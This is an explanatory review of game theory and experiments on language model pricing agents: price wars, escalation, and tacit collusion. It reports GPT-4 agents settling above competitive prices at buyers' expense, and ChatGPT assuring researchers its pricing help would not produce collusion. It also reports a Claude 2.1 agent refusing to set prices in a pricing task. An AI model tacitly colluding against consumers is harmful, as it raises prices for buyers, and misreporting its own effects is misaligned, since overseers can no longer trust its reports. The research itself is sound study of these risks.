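# Price wars, escalation and collusion among language model agents in repeated games

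## What are these agents, and what counts as a race to the bottom?

A language model agent is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a program calls repeatedly to choose actions. Each call includes instructions, a record of past rounds and usually some notes that the model wrote earlier. The model replies with text, and the program turns part of that text into a move. When several such agents set prices in one market, or bid against one another in a series of auctions, they play what economists call a repeated game, in which the same interaction recurs over many rounds and players can respond to earlier moves. Prices in these games sometimes fall to cost and sometimes settle close to what a monopolist would charge. Whether either outcome is bad depends on whether one considers the sellers or their customers. A price war, in which sellers keep cutting prices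 in response to each other's cuts, hurts the sellers and usually benefits their customers.

### Why a firm would use one

Firms automated their pricing long before language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, over a third of the vendors used pricing software in 2015. The paper's own experiments used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. At mid-range settings, a pair of these algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is too long for any shop to wait.

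A language model comes already trained and takes instructions in plain English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer argue in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that this removes a main barrier to adoption, and they list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the businesses that have taken up generative AI for pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that software vendors also offer designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, stock and pricing systems. Those agents prepare price changes for a person to approve, whereas in the experiments the model sets the price directly.

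The general argument for algorithmic pricing is that it lets prices adjust faster to market conditions. Fisher (2025) cites evidence that landlords' pricing software made rents more responsive to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. But Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that US consumers are angry and confused about tools that predict how customers will respond to a price. They also count at least 30 states where legislators considered pricing bills in 2026. Neither these tools nor the landlords' software necessarily uses a language model, and there is little public evidence on how many firms let one set prices unsupervised.

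### One round of play

Many later pricing experiments reuse the design of Fish and colleagues, in which two sellers, each with its own agent, compete for 300 rounds. In every round the program sends each agent a prompt with five parts:

- a goal in lay terms, chiefly to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of producing a unit, and a price that no customer would exceed;
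- the last 100 rounds of market history, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit;
- two short files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, which the model wrote in the previous round;
- a template for the reply, which asks for observations, new contents for both files and, last of all, a price.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also a machine. The agents can communicate only through the prices they set.

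An example in the paper's appendix shows how the loop works. In round 9 both sellers charged $1.80 for a product that cost them $1 to make. Each sold 40.83 units and earned $32.66. The program added these figures to the history and called the model for round 10. Above the history, the new prompt included the plan from the model's previous reply, which was to stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor. But that reply had set the price at $1.80, five cents below the rival's last price of $1.85, so the model can set a price that departs from its own plan. The model then had to write new notes and choose a price for round 10, which the program would use to calculate the sales and profits for the round 11 prompt.

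The notes are there because a language model retains nothing between calls. Fish and colleagues tested how much the notes matter by making an agent built on GPT-4 the only seller in a market. The agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased both files between rounds, even though the price history was still in the prompt.

Other experimenters vary the model's deployment, which is everything around the model that shapes its choices (the prompt, the memory, the data shown, the form of the output and how often it acts). In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) supply only the previous round's prices and the agent's running total of profit. In one of the set-ups that Bichler and colleagues use, the model replies once every 25 rounds with a set of probabilities over possible prices, and the program uses those probabilities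 to draw the actual prices.

### The market behind the numbers

In price competition, or Bertrand competition, sellers set prices and buyers decide how much to buy. In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, sellers decide how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers buy all of it.

The difference between price and quantity competition is large when the goods are identical. Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 1. If they set prices and buyers always choose the cheaper offer, a seller charging more than 1 can lose every sale to a rival who charges slightly less. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 1, where neither gains by changing its price alone. If they instead choose quantities, and the price is 10 minus total output, each does best to produce 3 units when the other produces 3, and the price is 4. (A cartel would produce 4.5 units in total and sell them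 at 5.5.) Quantity competition keeps prices higher because a seller that produces more wins only the extra units, whereas a small price cut can win the whole market.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of the one-round game. It equals cost in the first of these two markets and is well above cost in the second.

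Most of the experiments use price competition with differentiated goods, where some buyers prefer one product enough to pay more for it. A seller who charges more than the rival then loses some customers and keeps others. The usual demand formula is the logit:

$$q_i = \beta\,\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantity seller $i$ sells, $p_i$ is its price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The scale factor $\beta$ can stand for the number of potential buyers. $\mu$ measures how different the products are. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, the products become identical and the cheapest one gets all the sales.

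Calvano and colleagues set quality at 2, the appeal of buying nothing at 0, $\mu$ at 0.25 and unit cost at 1. Fish and colleagues kept those values and chose $\beta = 100$ because they thought a language model would find "80.4 units" more natural than "0.804 units". When both sellers charge 1.80, $e^{(2-1.8)/0.25}$ is about 2.23, so each seller gets $2.23/(2.23+2.23+1)$, or 41 per cent, of the potential buyers, which matches the sales in round 9.

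Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices from this formula. Write $c$ for unit cost and $s$ for the share of potential buyers who choose one particular seller. The competitive price $p^N$ and the monopoly price $p^M$, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, then satisfy

$$p^N = c+\frac{\mu}{1-s}, \qquad p^M = c+\frac{\mu}{1-2s}.$$

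The monopoly markup is larger because a firm that owns both products keeps the customers who switch from one to the other when a price rises. Since $s$ depends on the price, each equation must be solved numerically. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Roughly 6% of potential buyers purchase nothing at the competitive price, compared with 27% at the monopoly price. Both benchmarks are specific to this market. If $\mu$ were 0.05, the competitive price would be about 1.10, and with a third seller, Lee and Park report a competitive price of 1.37 and a monopoly price of 2.00.

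### A score between competition and monopoly

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers place profit on a common scale. The collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain, is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Competition scores 0 and monopoly scores 1. In the standard market the benchmark profits are 22.29 and 33.75 per seller. Round 9 of the example, with 32.66 each, therefore scores $(32.66-22.29)/(33.75-22.29)$, or about 0.90.

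The round 9 score doesn't show where the two sellers' prices ended up, because they were still falling from 2.15 and 2.00 three rounds earlier. Fish and colleagues average over the last 50 rounds for this reason, while Lee and Park average over the whole run. Garra computes the index from prices instead of profits, which gives round 9 a score of only 0.72. The profit-based score is higher because profit hardly changes as the price nears the monopoly level.

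A low score is also ambiguous, because prices can be too high as well as too low. If two sellers both charge 2.35, they lose so many buyers that each earns 22.29, exactly the competitive profit, and their index is 0. Lee and Park interpret values below 0 as destructive competition. That is often right, but confirming it requires checking the prices.

### High prices and collusion

Collusion is explicit when sellers agree on high prices through messages. It is tacit when sellers' reactions to each other keep prices high without an agreement, typically because a seller who cuts its price can expect its rival to do the same. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy mostly targets explicit collusion. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech for the US Justice Department, Daniel Glad discussed when algorithmic pricing becomes a crime. According to a lawyers' summary of the speech, published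 on Mondaq under the same title, prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, as they would for an old-fashioned cartel. Two agents that only watch and respond to each other's prices would seem not to meet that test.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome (one above the competitive price or profit) that learning algorithms produce without human design. Calvano and colleagues also want evidence that the algorithms follow a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes a price cut unprofitable. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal weight.

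There is a good argument for the narrower usage. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning algorithms choose quantities. The algorithms held output below the Nash level, which raised prices, and held it even lower when they had no memory of past moves. Without memory a seller cannot punish a rival, so those high prices look more like a failure to learn than like collusion. The distinction matters in practice because a firm would soon replace software that prices badly by mistake but has good reason to keep software that colludes profitably. Both can produce the same average price, so an experimenter has to force a price cut and see how the rival responds.

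### Who bears the loss

A race to the bottom is a sequence of responses that are each attractive to the player making them but together leave all the players worse off on the measure in question. In a pricing game, only the sellers are players, because buyers make no moves. Buyers may gain what the sellers lose.

We can quantify this with the logit formula. The table shows amounts per round in the standard two-seller market. The buyers' gain is the money value to them of having these products on sale at that price, compared with buying nothing.

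| Both sellers charge | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 (above monopoly) | 44.6 | 10.0 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 | 1.00 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 (cost) | 0.0 | 117.6 | 117.6 | −1.95 |
| 0.80 (below cost) | −19.9 | 137.4 | 117.5 | −2.81 |

When prices fall from the monopoly to the competitive level, the sellers lose about 23 and the buyers gain about 39. For the sellers this is a race to the bottom, but a competition authority would welcome it. If prices then fall to cost, almost all of the buyers' further gain comes out of the sellers' profits, and the combined total for buyers and sellers barely changes.

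Prices below cost cannot last, because every sale loses money. Even a price equal to unit cost leaves nothing for rent or salaries. If one seller gives up, the survivor's most profitable price in this market is about 1.80. With only one product left to choose from, the buyers' gain drops to about 29, less than when two sellers charged the monopoly price. In the standard experiment, sellers never exit, even if they lose money in every round. So when Lee and Park find that a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, stays below cost round after round, the buyers' gain in the simulation probably overstates what real customers would get.

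Some conduct harms both sellers and buyers. The top row of the table is a mild case, since at 2.35 the sellers earn less than at the monopoly price and the buyers are also far worse off. Escalation, in which each move is larger, costlier or more hostile than the one it answers, can also harm both groups. If two sellers spend money sabotaging each other's listings, they end up with less profit, and their customers have fewer working listings to buy from. In the sellers' accounts alone, that loss can look the same as the loss from an ordinary price war.

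## How can sensible replies leave every player worse off?

Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge the monopoly price of 1.92, and each earns about 33.7 per round. They then take turns setting a new price, each picking the one that earns it the most in the current round, assuming the other seller's price won't change. Economists call this a myopic best response. In the logit market, it satisfies the same equation as the competitive price, $p = c+\mu/(1-s)$, except that the seller's share $s$ now depends on the rival's current price. Solving the equation again after each move gives the following sequence, with profits per round.

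| Move | New price | Mover's profit before | Mover's profit after | Other seller's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 1.66 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 20.1 |
| B replies | 1.55 | 20.1 | 30.5 | 23.7 |
| A replies | 1.51 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| B replies | 1.49 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Limit | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

Each price cut raises the profit of the seller who makes it, but after four cuts both sellers earn far less than they did at the start. The first cut is an attempt to gain extra profit, and each later one recovers part of what the seller lost to the other's last cut. Even A, who cut first, has earned only 64.9 in total after two rounds, compared with the 67.5 it would have earned if neither price had changed.

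In most of the experiments the sellers move at the same time, so their profits fall short of what they expected sooner. Both cut to 1.66 expecting to earn 41.2, but each earns 29.3. Prices then go through the same sequence.

The descent slows because each cut is smaller than the one it answers. If one seller cuts its price by 10 cents near the competitive price, the other's best reply is to cut by only about 4 cents, because a deeper cut would give up margin on customers who prefer its product anyway. The best reply can even be a higher price than the rival's. If the rival charges 1.00, which is cost, the best response is 1.32, which earns 6.9 from the customers who stay. No best response in this market can be lower than 1.25, which is cost plus $\mu$, because the share $s$ is never negative.

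### Identical goods and the traveler's dilemma

When the goods are identical, sellers have no such customers to keep. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, describe a market in which buyers want 100 units at any price up to $200, production costs nothing, and sellers choose whole-dollar prices. If both sellers charge $200, each sells 50 units and earns $10,000. If one drops its price to $199, it sells all 100 units and earns $19,900, while the other earns nothing. The other seller's best reply to $199 is $198, and the undercutting continues from there.

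The undercutting stops $1 or $2 above cost. A seller facing a price of $1 earns $50 by matching it and nothing by going lower. Halpern and Pass list $0 and $1 as the equilibrium prices, but $2 is also an equilibrium, because a seller who cut to $1 would sell twice as much at half the price and earn the same. Since buyers purchase the same 100 units throughout, they save every dollar that the sellers lose as the price falls.

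Pricing below cost is never a best response, whether or not the goods are identical, because a seller can always avoid the loss by charging more, even if it then sells nothing. An agent that prices below cost may therefore have made a mistake, be testing demand, be following a rule that ignores cost, or be trying to drive the rival out and then raise its own price.

Players can also reason through the whole descent before anyone moves. In the traveler's dilemma, an airline has damaged two travelers' identical suitcases and asks each traveler, separately, to claim between $2 and $100. If the claims match, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, it pays both travelers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who claimed less and minus $2 for the one who claimed more. If both claim $100, each gets $100. But a traveler who expects the other to claim $100 can get $101 by claiming $99. If both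 expect a claim of $99, each does better by claiming $98, and the same reasoning leads them down to $2, the only Nash equilibrium.

Hardly anyone plays the equilibrium claim of $2. Halpern and Pass cite a test in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies. Of the 45 who named a single claim, 33 chose $95 or more and only three chose $2. Matched against all the entries, a claim of $97 did best, averaging $85.09, and a claim of $2 did worst, averaging $3.92. The size of the adjustment also matters, although the equilibrium is the same for any adjustment above $1. In another experiment they cite, people facing a small adjustment made high claims and kept making them when the game was repeated. When the adjustment was large, claims started much lower and fell to the minimum within a few rounds.

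Halpern and Pass explain this with regret, the gap between what a player received and the most it could have received given the other player's claim. With a $2 adjustment, claims from $96 to $100 never leave a player more than $3 short, whereas a claim of $2 can leave it $97 short. A large adjustment makes high claims risky, so cautious players start lower. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024) found the same sensitivity to the adjustment in two small open models, Solar and Mistral, but it measured how the models rated the options and didn't have them play repeated rounds.

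I think the regret account is a better guide to a player's first move than to later ones. A player who has watched a rival claim $97 for several rounds no longer needs to guard against every possible claim, so $96 starts to look attractive.

### When patience stops the descent

A seller that cares about later rounds has a reason not to cut its price first if it expects its rival to respond. Economists have long studied this idea; Fish and colleagues cite Stigler (1964) and Friedman (1971). In the simplest version, both sellers charge the monopoly price until one cuts, then both charge the competitive price permanently.

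Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit due next round. A patient seller has a $\delta$ close to 1. Let $\pi^M$ and $\pi^N$ again be a seller's monopoly and competitive profits, and let $\pi^D$ be what it earns in the one round when it undercuts a rival who is still at the monopoly price. Keeping the price up is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cutting is worth $\pi^D+\delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. The seller therefore holds its price if

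$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the drop in profit from that round to the price war that follows. In the standard market the threshold is $(41.17-33.75)/(41.17-22.29)$, or about 0.39. With identical goods it is about one half, because undercutting roughly doubles a seller's profit for one round and the price war then reduces it to zero.

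A seller needs very little patience to meet a threshold of 0.39. A shop that changes its prices daily and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a $\delta$ of about 0.9999. A much milder punishment, one round at the competitive price followed by a return to the monopoly price, costs the cutter 11.46 and still deters it if $\delta$ is at least 0.65. Slow reactions make deterrence harder, because a cutter keeps earning the high profit until its rival responds. But even if the rival takes 25 rounds to respond, permanent punishment deters a seller whose $\delta$ is above 0.96.

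So impatience is unlikely to start a price war between automated sellers. Expectations are a bigger obstacle to keeping prices high, because the threat of punishment works only on a seller that believes it, and charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. In theory, a known final round also makes the scheme fail. No punishment can follow the last round, so both sellers charge the competitive price in it. They then have nothing to lose by cutting prices in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

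Maskin and Tirole argue in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) that once a seller has cut its price, a permanent price war hurts the punisher too. Sellers who can negotiate would therefore want to end it. If they can foresee this, the threat of a price war no longer deters the first cut.

### Price cycles

Some markets have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of prices at which both sellers would stay put. Edgeworth showed this in 1925 for firms that can produce only a limited amount, and suggested that prices in such a market would fall step by step, jump back up, and start to fall again. In *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices*, Wadhwa, Verma and colleagues (2025) model a market where some customers are loyal to one manufacturer. They find that fairly coarse price steps can let both manufacturers keep a profit margin, while very fine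 steps can leave the game without an equilibrium.

Maskin and Tirole showed that these Edgeworth cycles can arise between patient firms with no limit on production. In their example, two firms with no production costs sell identical goods and take turns choosing from seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. The monopoly price is 3/6. Each firm responds only to the other's current price.

In one equilibrium, a firm responds to a price of 5/6 by charging 4/6 and to 4/6 by charging 3/6, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches zero. At zero neither firm earns anything, and both would like the price to go back up. But the firm that raises its price to 5/6 makes no sales while the other undercuts it at 4/6, so each would rather the other went first. Each firm therefore raises its price on its turn only with some probability, which is about 0.7 by Maskin and Tirole's formula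 when the firms are very patient.

Over the whole cycle, the two firms together earn about 52 per cent of the monopoly profit. Maskin and Tirole prove that patient firms in any symmetric cycle of this kind together earn at least half the monopoly profit. Anyone who saw only the stretch of falling prices would take it for a price war driving prices down to cost. An average over 50 rounds could also mislead, by giving a moderate price that neither firm charged for long.

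The same seven-price market has a second equilibrium, in which both firms stay at 3/6. Each earns 4.5 per round, in units where the monopoly profit is 9. A firm that cuts to 2/6 earns 8 in that round, but the other firm responds by cutting to 1/6. The first firm then earns nothing for two rounds before the price returns to 3/6. It makes 8 over the three rounds, instead of the 13.5 it would have made by staying at 3/6.

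Demand, costs and patience are the same in both cases, but the firms have different expectations of each other. A firm in the cycle undercuts because it correctly expects its rival to undercut whatever it does. Maskin and Tirole call this mistrust "a self-justifying attitude". It is therefore hard to predict from the market alone which pattern two pricing agents will fall into. A change in the market can also start a price war between firms that had been keeping prices high. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a small rise in demand may do this, because the first firm to respond cuts its price to win a larger share of the bigger market.

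### Rules that multiply

Prices in the logit market converge under best responses because each seller changes its price by less than its rival just did. Prices set by fixed rules may not converge. Suppose seller A always charges $a$ times B's price and B always charges $b$ times A's. Each round, in which both sellers move once, multiplies both prices by $ab$, so prices grow without limit if $ab$ is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1.

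*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the best-known case. Eisen, a biologist, found two new copies of an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, on Amazon for more than a million dollars each, alongside used copies from $35.54. He watched the listings for about a week. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The two multipliers combine to 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate a book listed at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days.

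Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, which would require a markup. Neither rule had a maximum price or depended on what a buyer might pay. The price peaked on 18 April 2011, and the next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed to $134.97. The intervention seems to have corrected the prices without changing the rules, because Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported a higher price of $237.19 on 23 April.

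The same arithmetic applies to falling prices. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 per cent, each round multiplies the price by about 0.98, so the price halves about every 35 rounds. It eventually falls below cost unless someone has programmed a minimum. This is one way automated sellers can reach prices that no best response would produce, even if neither seller is hostile.

### The dollar auction

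A spiral can also continue because stopping means taking a loss. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder wins the dollar but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) works through an example in which A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25. If A stops, A loses 20 cents, but winning with a bid of 30 cents would earn A 70 cents. B then faces the same choice. Once A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar, A loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. The bids can therefore exceed the value of the prize, at which point even the winner loses money.

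Shubik reported that when he played the game at parties, total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". He regarded the escalation as a paradox, and several later theorists called the bidders irrational. O'Neill and Leininger removed the escalation from their models by giving all bidders the same spending limit. The limit creates a last possible bid, and players can reason backwards from it to see that a bidding war isn't worth starting.

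*Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) argues that this reasoning doesn't carry over to an auction with no last bid. Lescanne uses the proof checker Coq to show that both bidders always stopping is not an equilibrium in the unlimited game, because if B will never bid, A can buy the dollar for a few cents. In the equilibria he finds, one bidder always continues and the other always stops. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (Lescanne and Perrinel, 2018) concludes that bidding is rational for someone who assumes that the opponent will stop.

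This argument justifies each bid better than the escalation as a whole. In both of Lescanne's equilibria, one player gives up at once, so the bidding never escalates. It escalates only when both players continue, each expecting the other to stop, and every new bid shows that one of them was wrong. Lescanne counts a player as rational if its strategy belongs to some equilibrium, even if the opponent is not playing the other strategy in that equilibrium. A stricter standard would require the player to revise its expectation after, say, ten raises.

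Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analyse the original game without a spending limit and let players randomise. Once two bidders are in a contest with 5-cent steps, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing bidder raises with probability 90 per cent. Raising costs that bidder another 10 cents and gives a 10 per cent chance that the other stops and the bidder wins the dollar, so the expected gain is zero. Neither bidder is making a mistake, yet in this equilibrium the auctioneer collects more than a dollar in about 39 per cent of such contests, and three dollars or more in about 5 per cent.

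But Ødegaard and Zheng prove that expected revenue can't exceed the value of the prize in any equilibrium. They attribute escalation to poor coordination among many possible equilibria. In the equilibrium that is best for the bidders, someone bids 5 cents and nobody tops it, because anyone who did would expect a bidding war that used up the whole dollar. Rational play can therefore explain an occasional three-dollar sale, but not parties where such sales are normal. Shubik recommended holding the auction when spirits were high, and if his experience was typical, some of those bidders were making errors.

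Whether anyone besides the bidders loses depends on where the money goes. In Shubik's game, the auctioneer collects everything the bidders waste. Ødegaard and Zheng compare this with the Netflix Prize of 2006, which offered a million dollars for a better film-recommendation algorithm. They say Netflix benefited from the losing teams' work too. In an arms race, nobody collects the losing side's spending, so the same sequence of bids is a loss to everyone.

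## Why do language model sellers often settle above the competitive price?

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing software could learn to keep prices high without instructions to do so. Their Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices and responded only to both sellers' prices in the previous round. After training, their collusion index was about 0.85. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the other responded with a cut that looked like punishment, and then both prices climbed back. But training took hundreds of thousands of rounds and prepared each seller for only one opponent. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different training runs, the index dropped to about 0.2, and tens of thousands of further rounds recovered only part of the drop. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price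 Competition*, argue that such slow learners are badly suited to changing markets, and they see no evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. Most of the simpler learning algorithms they tested settled at or near the competitive price.

Language models need no such training, so these doubts don't apply to them. Fish and colleagues tested whether the models would price above the competitive level without it.

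### Two prompts, two price levels

The first experiment tested which models could set a sensible price without a competitor. Each of five models set prices in three runs of 300 rounds. GPT-4 settled on the monopoly price in every run, and from round 101 it captured 99 per cent of the possible profit in 96 per cent of rounds. None of the other models found the monopoly price in any run. Two of the three Claude 2.1 runs ended by round 6 because the model refused to set a price, in one case on the grounds that its advice might take advantage of consumers.

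The main experiment therefore used GPT-4 for both sellers, in the 300-round market described earlier, with no messages between them. Two versions of the instructions both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore many pricing strategies. Prompt 1 added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability". Prompt 2 instead allowed "risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both sellers used Prompt 1 in 21 runs and Prompt 2 in another 21. A language model might treat $1.80 differently from $18, so a third of the runs had a unit cost of 1, a third 3.2 and a third 10. The prices below are multiples of unit cost.

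Under Prompt 2, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. Each seller earned 28.6 on average, which gives a collusion index of 0.55. Prompt 1 led to much higher prices, which in some runs were above the monopoly price. The sellers' joint profits under Prompt 1 came close to the monopoly level. Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

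By the logit formula, if both sellers charge 1.69 instead of the competitive price, then each round they gain about 16 in total and buyers lose about 20.

Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and the answer was yes in all 20 trials with each prompt, so the two prompts did not differ in the model's knowledge of this effect. A shopkeeper would also have learned little by asking the model about collusion. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether its pricing help would lead to collusion with other sellers, and it replied that it would not.

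### Price wars in the agents' notes

In theory, a seller keeps its price up if it expects a cut to start a price war. To look for signs of that expectation, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and searched them for "price war" or "pricing war". Only 239 sentences, about one in 370, contained either phrase.

Some of the 239 sentences might have been plans to start a price war, so the researchers used a second model to turn each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They then checked whether each list was closer to the lists for examples such as "Avoid a price war" or for examples such as "Start a price war". Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to avoidance, and about 60 per cent of those came from Prompt 1. This method sorted all 14 test sentences correctly, though eight of them were the examples that defined the two categories.

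A sentence in a plan may not affect the price, as the earlier example showed, so Fish and colleagues tested for an effect using a method they call implantation. They restored a finished run to the moment before one of rounds 2 to 13. They then replaced one agent's PLANS file with a single sentence warning against a price war, emptied its INSIGHTS file and left the market history unchanged. The model chose a price, which they compared with the price it had originally set in that round. Three such sentences, tested across 42 runs, two agents and 12 rounds, gave 3,024 comparisons. They repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting.

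| Change in price after implanting | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a warning against price wars | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| advice to undercut | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The average effects are each a little under 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that each comparison changes several things at once, and that emptying the notes could move the price by itself. But the agents lost their notes in both versions of the test, so the gap of 0.077 between the two averages should come from the sentences.

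Under Prompt 1, the agents' own notes led to prices close to those that followed a price-war warning, while under Prompt 2 they led to prices closer to those that followed advice to undercut. Fish and colleagues conclude that Prompt 1 already disposes the model to avoid price wars, even when the phrase never appears in its plans.

They also sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of Prompt 2 consists of plans to keep undercutting the competitor, while the one most typical of Prompt 1 consists of plans to keep the price within a range that has been profitable. (Another group consists of proposals to reduce production costs, which the agents had no way of doing.)

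This is good evidence that the text in the notes affects the price, but weaker evidence about how much of the final price level comes from concern about price wars. Each implantation measures a single price, early in a run. In the last 50 rounds, the average price under Prompt 2 was 0.22 above the competitive price, nearly four times the effect of a warning under that prompt. A warning that stayed in the notes for 300 rounds might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure that.

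### How strongly the sellers react to each other

If sellers punish price cuts, a seller should lower its price after its rival does. Fish and colleagues looked for this in the prices themselves by estimating

$$p_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \gamma\, p_{i,t-1} + \delta\, p_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is a seller's price in round $t$, $p_{j,t-1}$ is its rival's price in the previous round, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for that seller in that run, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the error term. $\gamma$ measures how strongly a seller's price depends on its own last price, and $\delta$ how strongly it depends on its rival's. The estimates use rounds 101 to 300, when every agent had a full 100 rounds of history in its prompt.

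| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price, $\gamma$ | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price, $\delta$ | 0.103 | 0.022 |

All four numbers are positive, and the two for the prompt with the higher prices are larger than their counterparts for the other prompt. Fish and colleagues find this consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several rounds.

But the reactions are very small. If a rival cuts its price by 10 cents, a Prompt 1 seller lowers its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and a Prompt 2 seller by about 0.2 cents, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. If the rival's cut is permanent, the seller's response eventually reaches $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of that cut, which is 2 cents under Prompt 1 and 0.3 cents under Prompt 2.

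A seller with no interest in punishing its rival would react more than that. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that between the competitive and monopoly prices, a seller that maximizes only its current profit would respond to a rival's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price 3.6 to 4.4 cents.

Such a mild reaction would not deter a price cut either. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. If one of them cuts its price to 1.61 and keeps it there, it earns 36.4 in the first round. The Prompt 1 coefficients imply that its rival will eventually lower its own price by about 4 cents. Even then, the seller that cut first earns 34.8 per round, so it stays better off indefinitely.

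That calculation assumes the rival would respond to a large, sudden cut as it does to the small changes in the data, which it might not. Fish and colleagues point out that prices show only what happened, so they would not show a threat that worked and never had to be carried out.

Even a positive coefficient on the rival's last price may not indicate punishment. Tran and Yu ran the same protocol with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and told one version that only the current round's profit counted. Punishment serves no purpose under that instruction, but the coefficient was still 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

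When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, stronger reactions no longer went with higher prices. Prompt 1 again gave the higher prices, averaging 1.73 against 1.40 for Prompt 2 in the runs with a unit cost of 1, but its coefficient on the rival's price was lower, at 0.077 against 0.165. DeepSeek's prices were also much stickier, with own-price coefficients of 0.92 under Prompt 1 and 0.83 under Prompt 2. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a seller would eventually match a rival's permanent price cut almost in full under either prompt, but two prices that merely drifted down together would give similar estimates.

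### Punishment, inertia or poor search?

A threat can deter a seller even if nobody would carry it out. This may explain GPT-4's results: the agents' notes contain warnings against starting a price war, so large cuts are rare and the agents get little evidence of how mildly their rivals would react. In another of Fish and colleagues' experiments, one seller used Prompt 1 and the other used Prompt 2. The Prompt 2 seller charged less than its rival and earned more, as one would expect if the rival's punishment was weak.

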